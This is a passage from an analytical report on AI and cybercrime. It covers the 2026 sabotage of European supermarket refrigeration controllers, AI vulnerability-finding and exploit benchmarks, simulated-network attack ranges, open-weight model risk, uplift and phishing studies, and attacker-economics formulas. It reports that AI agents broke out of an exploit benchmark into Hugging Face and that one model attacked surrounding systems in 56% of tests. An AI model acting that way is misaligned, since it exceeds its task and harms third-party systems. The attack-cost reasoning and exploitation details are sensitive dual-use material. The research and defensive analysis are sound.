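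Early reports put the number of affected stores at 350 or more, including branches of Carrefour, Intermarché, Monoprix and Coopérative U. Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026) still gave that figure on 30 October. On 9 November, after four weeks of investigation, the French government put the number at about 700. Both figures refer to the October attacks, and the first was a minimum, so the increase doesn't mean that the attacks had spread to more French shops. Smaller businesses may account for some of the difference, because they are easier for journalists to miss than supermarket chains. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) lists butchers, a slaughterhouse and cooperative food-processing plants among the victims.

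The second wave came on the night of 1–2 November and mostly hit different countries from the first. Xinhua's *EU says supermarket cyberattacks not isolated, investigations ongoing* (2026) listed seven affected countries on 3 November: Ireland, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Estonia and Finland. Six days later, Martin counted at least 11. gHale's *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (2026) reported dozens of stores, so the early figures suggest that this wave hit more countries but fewer shops than the first.

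Somebody also tampered with cold storage at three sites of the French national blood service. A separate monitoring system raised the alarm in time to save the stored products, according to DomainTools Investigations. When Matishak (2026) described the case in *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks*, it was unclear whether it was connected to the supermarket attacks.

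On 4 November, the European Commission, ENISA and Europol's cybercrime centre issued a joint statement with two EU networks, one of national incident-response teams and one of the authorities that manage large cyber crises. They called for immediate protective measures. According to CERT-SE's summary, they advised organisations to check whether the current warnings apply to their refrigeration or other connected control systems, follow the advice of national response teams and suppliers, and install security updates quickly. The summary does not mention AI, and the same advice would have made sense ten years ago.

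### How the attackers got in

DomainTools Investigations concludes that the controllers were reachable from the internet and still had their factory settings, including default passwords. Anyone who found one could log in and change the temperature, a method the company calls "trivial". The attackers apparently used only the controllers' normal functions, so they needed no malware, and their commands would have looked much like a technician's routine maintenance.

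This is an outside company's assessment, and at the end of October the French authorities had not yet established how the attackers first gained access. They may instead have exploited known vulnerabilities. The security company Claroty had found flaws in two widely used controllers, the Danfoss AK-SM 800A and the Copeland XWEB Pro. Food & Drink Business reports that an attacker could use these flaws to manipulate the cooling while the system continued to show normal temperatures. Both manufacturers had released fixes, but some Danfoss customers were still running old versions. Danfoss had also stopped supporting two older models, so their owners could only replace or isolate them. However, the October attacks affected equipment from several manufacturers, and investigators haven't shown that the flaws Claroty found played any part.

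The industry had known about both weaknesses for years. *Hackers expose vulnerable refrigeration systems*, an older Cooling Post article, reports that researchers ran a basic scan and found hundreds of installations from one British manufacturer open to attack because their users had never changed the default password. In 2022, attackers hit 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 in Israel in a similar way, according to Danfoss. Two days after the French attacks, Reuters found at least 4,500 Danfoss controller interfaces that anyone could reach over the internet. Not all of these were necessarily vulnerable, but the number gives some idea of how many potential targets there were.

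With so many open controllers, an attacker can reach 700 stores without much labour. Suppose it takes five minutes to log in to one controller by hand and change its settings. One person would need about 58 hours for 700 stores, and ten people could finish in about six hours, less than a night. At ten seconds per controller, a simple script would finish in under two hours. Programmers wrote scripts like this long before language models existed.

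### Who did it

France blames Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It made the accusation on 9 November through a government centre that brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the military's cyber command and two intelligence services. Martin reports that the investigators found traces of Farsi text, and tools and infrastructure that the unit had used to survey other industrial equipment. They also found that the same hackers had targeted control equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, causing moderate disruption. Paris prosecutors have requested international arrest warrants.

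US agencies say that the Shahid Kaveh unit is also known as CyberAv3ngers, the group behind attacks on American water utilities in 2023. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) also links the unit to a wave of attacks on US industrial devices in 2024. Iranian officials called the French accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026).

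Two pro-Russian hacktivist groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, had already claimed the attacks in a video on 4 November. They named the brands of equipment involved and said they had used the controllers' existing functions. DomainTools Investigations considers the claim consistent with how the attacks worked and with the groups' history, but notes that the press had already published every detail in the video. Romania's national cybersecurity director called the attacks technically unsophisticated and said he did not suspect a state.

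DomainTools Investigations points out that nobody has independently verified either the French or the pro-Russian account. The French account is still much stronger. Attackers can plant Farsi text to mislead investigators, but an overlap with infrastructure from earlier operations is harder to fake. The groups in the video offered only information that a newspaper reader could have known, and hacktivists gain publicity from claiming an attack whether or not they carried it out.

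The Romanian director's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a state can use a default password as easily as anyone else. A capable group has no reason to use an expensive exploit on a controller it can get into without one. In May, Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, wrote that attacks on industrial systems had become simpler and used less sophisticated tools, largely for rational and technical reasons. It found that trivial security failings caused most incidents involving key production equipment.

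These accounts may also describe different attackers. The French report covers October but not the second wave, and Romania became a victim only in November. By then, anyone could have learned from press coverage of the French attacks what equipment to look for. Iranian officers could have carried out the first wave, and imitators some or all of the second. No one has published evidence for this, but it would explain why a state unit and hacktivists both seem plausible as attackers.

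Such uncertainty was common that autumn. Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026) reported on 22 November that only three of the recent incidents tallied by DigitalEurope, the main European technology industry association, had been linked to a culprit. When the attackers are unknown, it will usually be even harder to find out whether they used AI.

### Whether the attackers needed AI

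There is no sign of AI in the evidence Martin describes from the French investigation, in CERT-SE's summary of the joint statement, or in the technical findings of DomainTools Investigations. The attackers may still have used it, since attacks rarely leave traces of AI. They could have asked a language model to write the script, or to explain the manuals of several brands of controller.

Even so, AI would have been useful but not necessary. Attackers carried out similar sabotage at 56 stores in 2022, before language models could have helped them much. The French attacks were more than twelve times as large, but plentiful exposed equipment and a more ambitious attacker are enough to explain the difference.

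Judged by the four measures of industrialisation, the campaign was high in volume and required little skill. If the passwords really were the factory ones, it must also have been cheap. Its speed was less impressive. The attackers heated hundreds of fridges in one night, but Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that they had begun probing weeks earlier. Shops elsewhere in Europe had about 20 days between the two waves to take their controllers off the internet. Many evidently didn't, so an attacker who used AI to prepare a few days faster would have gained little.

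If an analyst recorded the French attacks as about 700 incidents, the resulting surge in automated attacks would be largely real, since the attackers probably automated their work, but it would not be evidence of whether AI was involved.

### What Finite State's AI found

AI could matter more once owners have changed their passwords, because attackers would then need vulnerabilities in the software. Finite State, a company that analyses the security of connected devices, tested whether AI can find them. According to Security Buzz, the company gave an AI-driven workflow an old version of the Danfoss AK-SM 800A's firmware, its built-in software. Finite State knew that this version contained three flaws that researchers had disclosed, but didn't tell the AI what to look for. The AI found two of the three within hours, working only from the compiled program, without the source code.

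One flaw could let an attacker bypass the login, and the other could let them run unauthorised commands. Together, the flaws might allow someone to force defrost cycles or switch off temperature alarms. Finite State confirmed the second flaw in a laboratory but checked the first only by analysing the code. It didn't carry out a complete remote attack, and there is no evidence that anyone used either flaw against the French supermarkets.

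The test has other limits. Finite State sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits from a good result. Three flaws in one product are too few to estimate a success rate, and the company chose firmware it knew was vulnerable. Someone searching an unfamiliar device doesn't know whether it has any flaws and may spend days on false leads. Claroty had published details of the flaws in August 2026, so the model could have seen a description of them before the test. Finite State calls the rediscovery independent, but a test on undisclosed flaws would rule out that possibility.

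Despite this, the result is believable, because AI has found many flaws in other software this year. AI's ability to find flaws matters more for refrigeration equipment than for office software. Analysing compiled firmware used to take a specialist a lot of time, and few specialists had a reason to spend it on supermarket freezers. The equipment can also stay in service for decades. If AI finds a new flaw in a controller that the manufacturer no longer supports, no patch will follow, and attackers will be able to use the flaw until the owner replaces the device.

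Manufacturers can run the same search first. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity and operational officer, argued in May that because of AI scanning, companies have no excuse for not knowing about vulnerabilities in their own products (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*, 2026). His argument is reasonable for products still on sale, although finding a flaw helps only if customers install the fix. For an old freezer controller, the owner's best protection is disconnecting it from the public internet, which would block most attackers whether they had an AI-written exploit or just the default password.

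## Controlled experiments: what AI systems can do in hacking and phishing tests

Finite State's test involved three known flaws in one freezer controller. In larger experiments, researchers give a model hundreds of flaws to exploit or a simulated company network to break into, and can record every step and its cost. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the hardest of these experiments. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into such a network in every completed attempt, without human help. A trial with 157 people found much smaller effects, but they used models from 2025.

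### Finding flaws and writing exploits

Most experiments use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can score. Researchers typically collect flaws that software makers have repaired, install the unrepaired software on an isolated computer and let a model work on it within a limited budget.

Benchmarks with similar names can test quite different abilities. CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw by writing an input that triggers it, which may do no more than crash the program. To exploit the flaw, the model also has to make the program do what an attacker wants, and modern software has protections against this. *ExploitGym* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this harder step, with several types of software and different protections switched on. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks, mostly from popular open-source programs, and covers finding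 a flaw, proving that it is real and writing a patch, so a high score would partly reflect defensive ability.

At the start of 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude's success rate on CyberGym had doubled in four months and that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write exploits, and only two succeeded. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

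*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that wrote an exploit for QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. This took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents working on the problem in parallel. Heelan warns that the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run JavaScript are at least ten times as complex. The essay's title used "industrialisation" ten months before Euronews did, but only to describe writing exploits.

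By September, AI systems had become much better at writing exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. As with Finite State's test, some of that score could come from memory of published descriptions. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

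Astra scored 39.0% on the newer flaws and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% suggests that memory helped with the original benchmark. But the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and with only 20 of them, each is worth five percentage points. While working on the newer flaws, Astra also found two undisclosed V8 flaws, which it can't have remembered, and used them in an exploit.

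Researchers can also avoid the memory problem by testing models on current products without planting any flaws. The security company Irregular did this with OpenAI's cooperation. Its FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and some require the model to find a new vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July.

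| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
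| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as a model about two months older. One of the zero-days it found, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products.

Irregular grouped the target systems by predicted difficulty, but its predictions evidently didn't quite match what is hard for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges than of the "Easy" ones, and Astra did better on "Hard" than on "Medium". A system that human specialists consider difficult to attack therefore isn't necessarily safe from AI.

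Strong protections still stop many attacks by these models, but no longer all of them. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge, and Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protections throughout. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, however, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. Both findings can be true, because the two companies used different targets and OpenAI doesn't specify how much its experts helped.

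High scores can also come from cheating. An agent that steals an answer gets credit for an exploit it never wrote, although breaking into the scoring system also takes some hacking ability. OpenAI's agents were running ExploitGym in July when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later turned the benchmark's hardest tasks into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

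Benchmarks leave out most of an attack. The model gets a private copy of the target and can crash it repeatedly without anyone noticing. A real attacker may not know which version a victim runs, and each failed attempt can raise an alarm. A browser exploit also needs someone to open a malicious page. Even a perfect score therefore shows only that finding or exploiting flaws is unlikely to hold an attacker back.

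### Attacks on whole simulated networks

To test more of the sequence, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through on its own. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with about 20 computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI planted the weaknesses that make the goal reachable. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a shorter attack on industrial equipment.

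*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two such ranges. Their results improved with the logarithm of the computing budget, which means roughly

steps completed = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens used),

where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens therefore adds about as many steps as raising it from 10 million to 100 million. Each further step costs more than the last, but the researchers saw no point at which extra spending stopped helping. A model that fails within a tester's budget may succeed for an attacker who spends more.

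In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then tested a newer version, which also solved Cooling Tower.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
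| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that succeed only some of the time. Six successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the true success rate, and three give an interval of 7% to 65%. The results from The Last Ones therefore don't show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Twelve successes in twelve are much more informative, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would achieve that less than 5% of the time.

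Zero Energy, the newest range, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave it stronger defences and did not plant a route in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI says both models treated the network as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

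AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Building a network and attacking it are different jobs, so those five months are not a fair comparison with the model's five hours, although some coverage used them that way. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same range.

The models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, because it had misconfigured the range. They had no passwords, but they were in a similar position to an intruder who already has a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence about lateral movement but weaker evidence about getting into a company from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

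Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once defenders started to remove it. Astra scored no better than its predecessor on Irregular's short evasion tasks, which suggests that evasion is still a weak point. This fits the real attacks in which agents were fast but left plenty of traces. If an intruder had a 52% chance of getting past each of three independent checks, it would pass all three in about 14% of attempts. Real checks aren't independent, however, and a company that never looks at its alerts has few effective checks.

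The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so an agent had fewer places to get in and fewer people to trick, but also less to search. The test is probably more realistic for a small company without a security team than for a bank. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

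Models have improved faster than AISI forecast. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The revision raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the February estimate.

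### Safeguards and the models anyone can download

AISI tested the OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public can do with them. Normally, the models refuse many requests, other programs monitor for misuse, and OpenAI can close accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this rate is per request, it overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying, but it also excludes the monitoring that can catch them. OpenAI gives vetted defenders wider access through its Daybreak programme.

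Criminals can avoid all of this with an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own or rented computers. Its developer can't see the requests, ban the user or withdraw the model. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse, but users can often undo that training. Some models rarely refuse to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

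Criminals' access to AI capabilities therefore depends more on the quality of open-weight models than on that of the best commercial ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index and checks when the best closed model had the same score as the current best open-weight model. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, so its cyber abilities roughly matched those of the best closed models in January or February.

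When Epoch AI created the index, it gathered about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test how well a model constructs exploits and give little information about whether it can move through a network or stay hidden. AISI measured both kinds of ability for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On the ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges. But if the difference is real, criminals with downloaded models are further behind in running whole attacks than in writing exploits.

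The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed models, though it concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight one for cyber tasks when it came out. Z.ai's tests of the successor, GLM-5.3, look more impressive. It came behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). However, Z.ai chose which models to compare, and Astra's much lower score on recent flaws shows how much ExploitBench can overstate a model's ability.

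An Epoch AI experiment published on 29 October gives better evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had spent about $2,000 for each successful exploit. Those exploits were cruder, even though Anthropic used a better model than any that could be downloaded at the time.

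This directly tests the claim that exploitation times are shrinking, because the exploit can exist before any ordinary user can patch. It doesn't show that criminals have done this to Firefox, and they would still need to lure people to a malicious page. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, but organisations can't close that gap themselves, even if they install updates on the first day.

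Price matters as well as capability. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on an AISI range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the network than the other three models, so extra runs may not help against a well-protected victim. But a criminal who doesn't care which company gets hacked could target 70 of them, and could do well even if the model succeeds only occasionally. This may help explain why the FBI found DeepSeek models on so many ARTEX installations.

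The gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to repair software before criminals can run similar models without restrictions. If it stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model with the abilities GPT-6 Astra had in September 2026 would appear in March or April 2027, though this extrapolation is shaky. The gap could be shorter, because AISI measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 but 4 to 7 months for the models it tested in 2026. It could also be longer, because the open-weight models in these comparisons match closed models from before the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview.

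Z.ai's recent progress suggests that catching up may not require much new infrastructure. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company attributing every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training of a finished base model, which is usually quicker than building a new one.

### People with and without AI

A model that can attack a network by itself may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know how to set it up or what to ask for. Uplift studies give people the same tasks with and without AI to measure how much it helps them. The best design is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so that the two groups should otherwise be similar.

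AISI commissioned a controlled experiment from the research institute RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants' skill levels varied, but the study was mainly about people less skilled than expert attackers.

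AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed any of the three full attacks. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

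AI may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. Suppose each group contained 40 novices, and 20% completed the attack without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point difference would run from about −1 to 37 points. The trial could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter to a police force. The speed comparison may also understate AI's effect, because it includes only people who finished. If AI helped weaker participants finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

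The novices gained most on the early questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them get started by giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue. If they are right, AI could lead more people to try hacking without making many of them good at it. Defenders would then see more frequent and more persistent attempts, mostly against known weaknesses.

Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal using an open-weight model would lose less time to refusals. The trial probably understates what the same people could have done with an equally good model that didn't refuse.

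The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The experiment ended in January 2026, before any model had completed The Last Ones. At that time, a participant had to understand much of the model's advice and act on it. With an agent that can work through a network alone, a beginner may need to supply only a goal and a way to start. Repeating the trial with GPT-6.2 Astra or GLM-5.3 could produce a much larger uplift, especially on the two attacks that almost nobody completed.

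Repeating RAND's trial with newer models would still leave two limitations. The trial had no third group using rented attack kits, or harmless imitations of them, so it can't show what AI adds to the services beginners can already buy. It also measured whether one person could complete one attack. Experienced attackers in the documented cases used AI to run many operations at once, and someone who used it to attack five companies instead of one would show no uplift in a test with a single target.

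A smaller, longer study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), followed one person with little experience for almost a year as they used an AI agent framework on challenges from a hacking competition. It compared their results with those of 29 people who had taken part in the competition the year before. Because the study had only one participant, who was learning throughout, and no random assignment, it can describe how someone learns to use such tools but can't separate the effect of AI from that of talent, practice or extra time.

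### Phishing tests

Phishing experiments need human participants, because whether an attack works depends on a person's judgement. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested how people respond to phishing messages that a language model had tailored to their work at four levels of personalisation. Participants found the most personalised messages more convincing than the least personalised ones and were more likely to say they would click.

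Messages seemed credible when their details matched a person's role and routines, but wrong, vague or inappropriate details made people suspicious. An attacker who lets a model guess what a company is like may therefore do worse than one who sends a short, general message. This makes research on a target more valuable, and attackers already use AI for that research.

Messages that mentioned a coworker were especially persuasive. But every message that did so was also at the highest level of personalisation, so the study can't show whether the coworker or the other details made them persuasive. In a better design, messages at every level would mention coworkers equally often.

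Among people who didn't intend to click, reporting the message became less common relative to deleting it as personalisation increased. This could matter to companies even if nobody clicks, because deleting a message protects only one person, while reporting it lets the security team warn everyone else and remove copies from other inboxes. Tailored messages may therefore stay in circulation longer, although the survey measured only what people said they would do.

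The participants also knew they were taking part in a study. They had time to think about each message and nothing to lose, while an employee with 50 unread emails may click without reading properly. People in a survey may also claim to be more careful than they are. Real click rates could be higher or lower than those in the study, which does not present its results as an estimate of real clicks.

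A company can measure the effect on real clicks by sending its staff harmless test messages and randomly assigning each person to one of three groups. A control group would get ordinary mass phishing, the second group would get messages tailored by a skilled person, and the third would get messages tailored by an AI. The difference between the last two groups would show whether AI writes more persuasive messages than a skilled person does. *Engineered Persuasion* can't show this, because a model generated all of its messages.

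For a criminal, though, the cost may matter more than the click rate. The cost of each stolen password is

*c* ÷ (*d* × *k* × *s*),

where *c* is the cost of a message, *d* the share of messages that get past the email filter, *k* the share of recipients who click and *s* the share of those who then enter their password.

In a hypothetical example, a person takes half an hour to research and write a tailored message, at a cost of $10, and an AI does it for 10 cents. If half the messages get through, 20% of recipients click and half of those enter a password, each password costs $200 with the human writer and $2 with AI. If the AI's messages got only half as many clicks, a password would still cost $4, so persuasion matters little when the costs differ this much.

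Filters could change the result more. If they detected the AI's messages and let only 1% through, each password would cost $100. Companies often set their filters to let test messages pass, so phishing trials usually measure only how staff behave once a message arrives.

Cloned voices bypass email filters, so experiments on them need a different design. Asking listeners whether a recording is real measures only whether they can recognise a fake when they are looking for one. A trial closer to real fraud would use the same script for every call, with a colleague's cloned voice for some people and an unfamiliar voice for others, and count how many in each group agreed to the request. Some people will obey any confident stranger, so the clone's effect is the difference between the two groups. The caller would also have to answer unexpected questions without awkward pauses, which a prepared recording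 can't do. Whatever the result, a company can protect itself by requiring staff to call back on a number they already have before they send money or reset a password.

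## Economic models and official forecasts: whether attackers or defenders gain more

ENISA's view that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders leaves open who gains more. Experiments can't settle that, because they test what a model can do, not whether criminals can profit from it. Simple economic models suggest that cheap AI makes many smaller victims profitable to attack. Defenders could still gain more in the long run if they install the fixes that AI makes possible. So far, software makers have fixed far more flaws than before, and experts have not seen a matching rise in attacks, but installing the fixes has become a problem.

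### What a cheaper attempt is worth

A criminal's average profit per target is

*p*(*V* − *k*) − *c*,

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what the criminal takes from a victim, *k* is the cost of collecting it and *c* is the cost of trying. The criminal pays *c* every time but *k* only after a success.

Suppose one attempt in 500 succeeds (*p* = 0.002), and each success brings in €5,000 but costs €2,000 to collect. Each success is then worth €3,000, so the average attempt earns €6 before its own cost. If a person does the work at €40 per attempt, the criminal loses €34 per target. If an AI agent does it for €1, the criminal gains €5 per target. A thousand attempts by the AI agent would cost €1,000, catch about two victims and make an average profit of €5,000.

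These values are illustrative, but €1 is plausible. A long run against one of AISI's simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it got less far than more expensive models. A cheap agent can also succeed less often than a person and still be profitable. At €1 per attempt, the criminal breaks even with one success in 3,000.

Setting the profit to zero gives the smallest takings that make a victim worth attacking, *V* = *k* + *c*/*p*.

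| Cost per attempt | Cost of collecting | Smallest takings worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| €40 | €2,000 | €22,000 |
| €10 | €2,000 | €7,000 |
| €1 | €2,000 | €2,500 |
| €0.10 | €2,000 | €2,050 |
| €1 | €500 | €1,000 |

When the cost of an attempt falls from €40 to €1, every victim who would yield between €2,500 and €22,000 becomes profitable to attack. That could include many small firms, clinics and schools. A further fall to €0.10 adds almost nobody, because the cost of collecting now makes up nearly all of the break-even amount. Even if attempts were free, a criminal would lose money on a victim who yields less than €2,000.

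Collecting includes sorting stolen files, negotiating and laundering the payment. AI can take over much of the first two, which would lower *k* and make still smaller victims worth attacking. Laundering is harder to automate, so it may determine how small a victim can be and still be worth attacking. Police also have the most effect there in this example, because doubling the cost of collecting raises the threshold by €2,000, while doubling the €1 cost of an attempt raises it by only €500.

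Collecting a ransom takes time as well as money. If a gang's AI agents break into a hundred companies a month but its members can handle only ten extortions, it will choose the ten richest victims. Cheap break-in attempts could therefore push some gangs towards larger victims, at least until AI can run the extortion too.

The limit doesn't apply to attackers who don't need to collect money. A hacktivist who wants to take a website offline gets the benefit, mostly publicity, as soon as the attack works, so *k* is close to zero. The same is true of someone who wants to spoil a supermarket's frozen food. Cheap attempts could therefore increase hacktivism and sabotage even if the need to launder money limits extortion.

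The formula also measures the attacker's profit rather than the harm, which can be very different. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused about £196 million in direct costs. Such an attack can be worthwhile for criminals even if they earn far less than that.

### Whether victims can price attackers out

A victim can respond by making attacks less likely to succeed. In the example, an attack pays only if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *c*/(*V* − *k*). That threshold is 1.3% when an attempt costs €40 and 0.03% when it costs €1. A company that used to deter criminals by keeping their chance of success at 1% would now have to make a break-in about thirty times less likely.

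*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) develops this idea in a model where both sides choose how much to spend. In one example, each attempt costs the attacker $10,000, and the attacker's possible gain and the defender's possible loss are both $100,000. Attackers spend most on moderately secure systems, because wide-open systems take little effort to breach and very secure ones offer little return. A defender who only partly improves security may therefore attract more effort from attackers. The alternative, which the paper calls going "all in", is to make the system secure enough that an attacker invests nothing.

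A well-run company might manage that if each attempt costs $10,000. At €1 per attempt it becomes much harder, and a bakery or a dental practice can't do it alone. The safety of small organisations depends largely on whether the companies that make and run their software find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

### More investment can help attackers first and defenders later

Researchers use the term "offence–defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending, but they measure it differently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes definitions based on the incentive to attack, the damage done, and the difficulty or efficiency of an attack. AI could move these measures in different directions. If it made attacking easier, so that attacks became ten times as common but each did a twentieth of the harm, total damage would halve.

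A common measure of the balance between attackers and defenders compares their spending. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border is almost useless because the enemy can walk around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as effective.

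They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. Any flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker. For *A* and *D* no larger than *N*, the attacker can expect to end up with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

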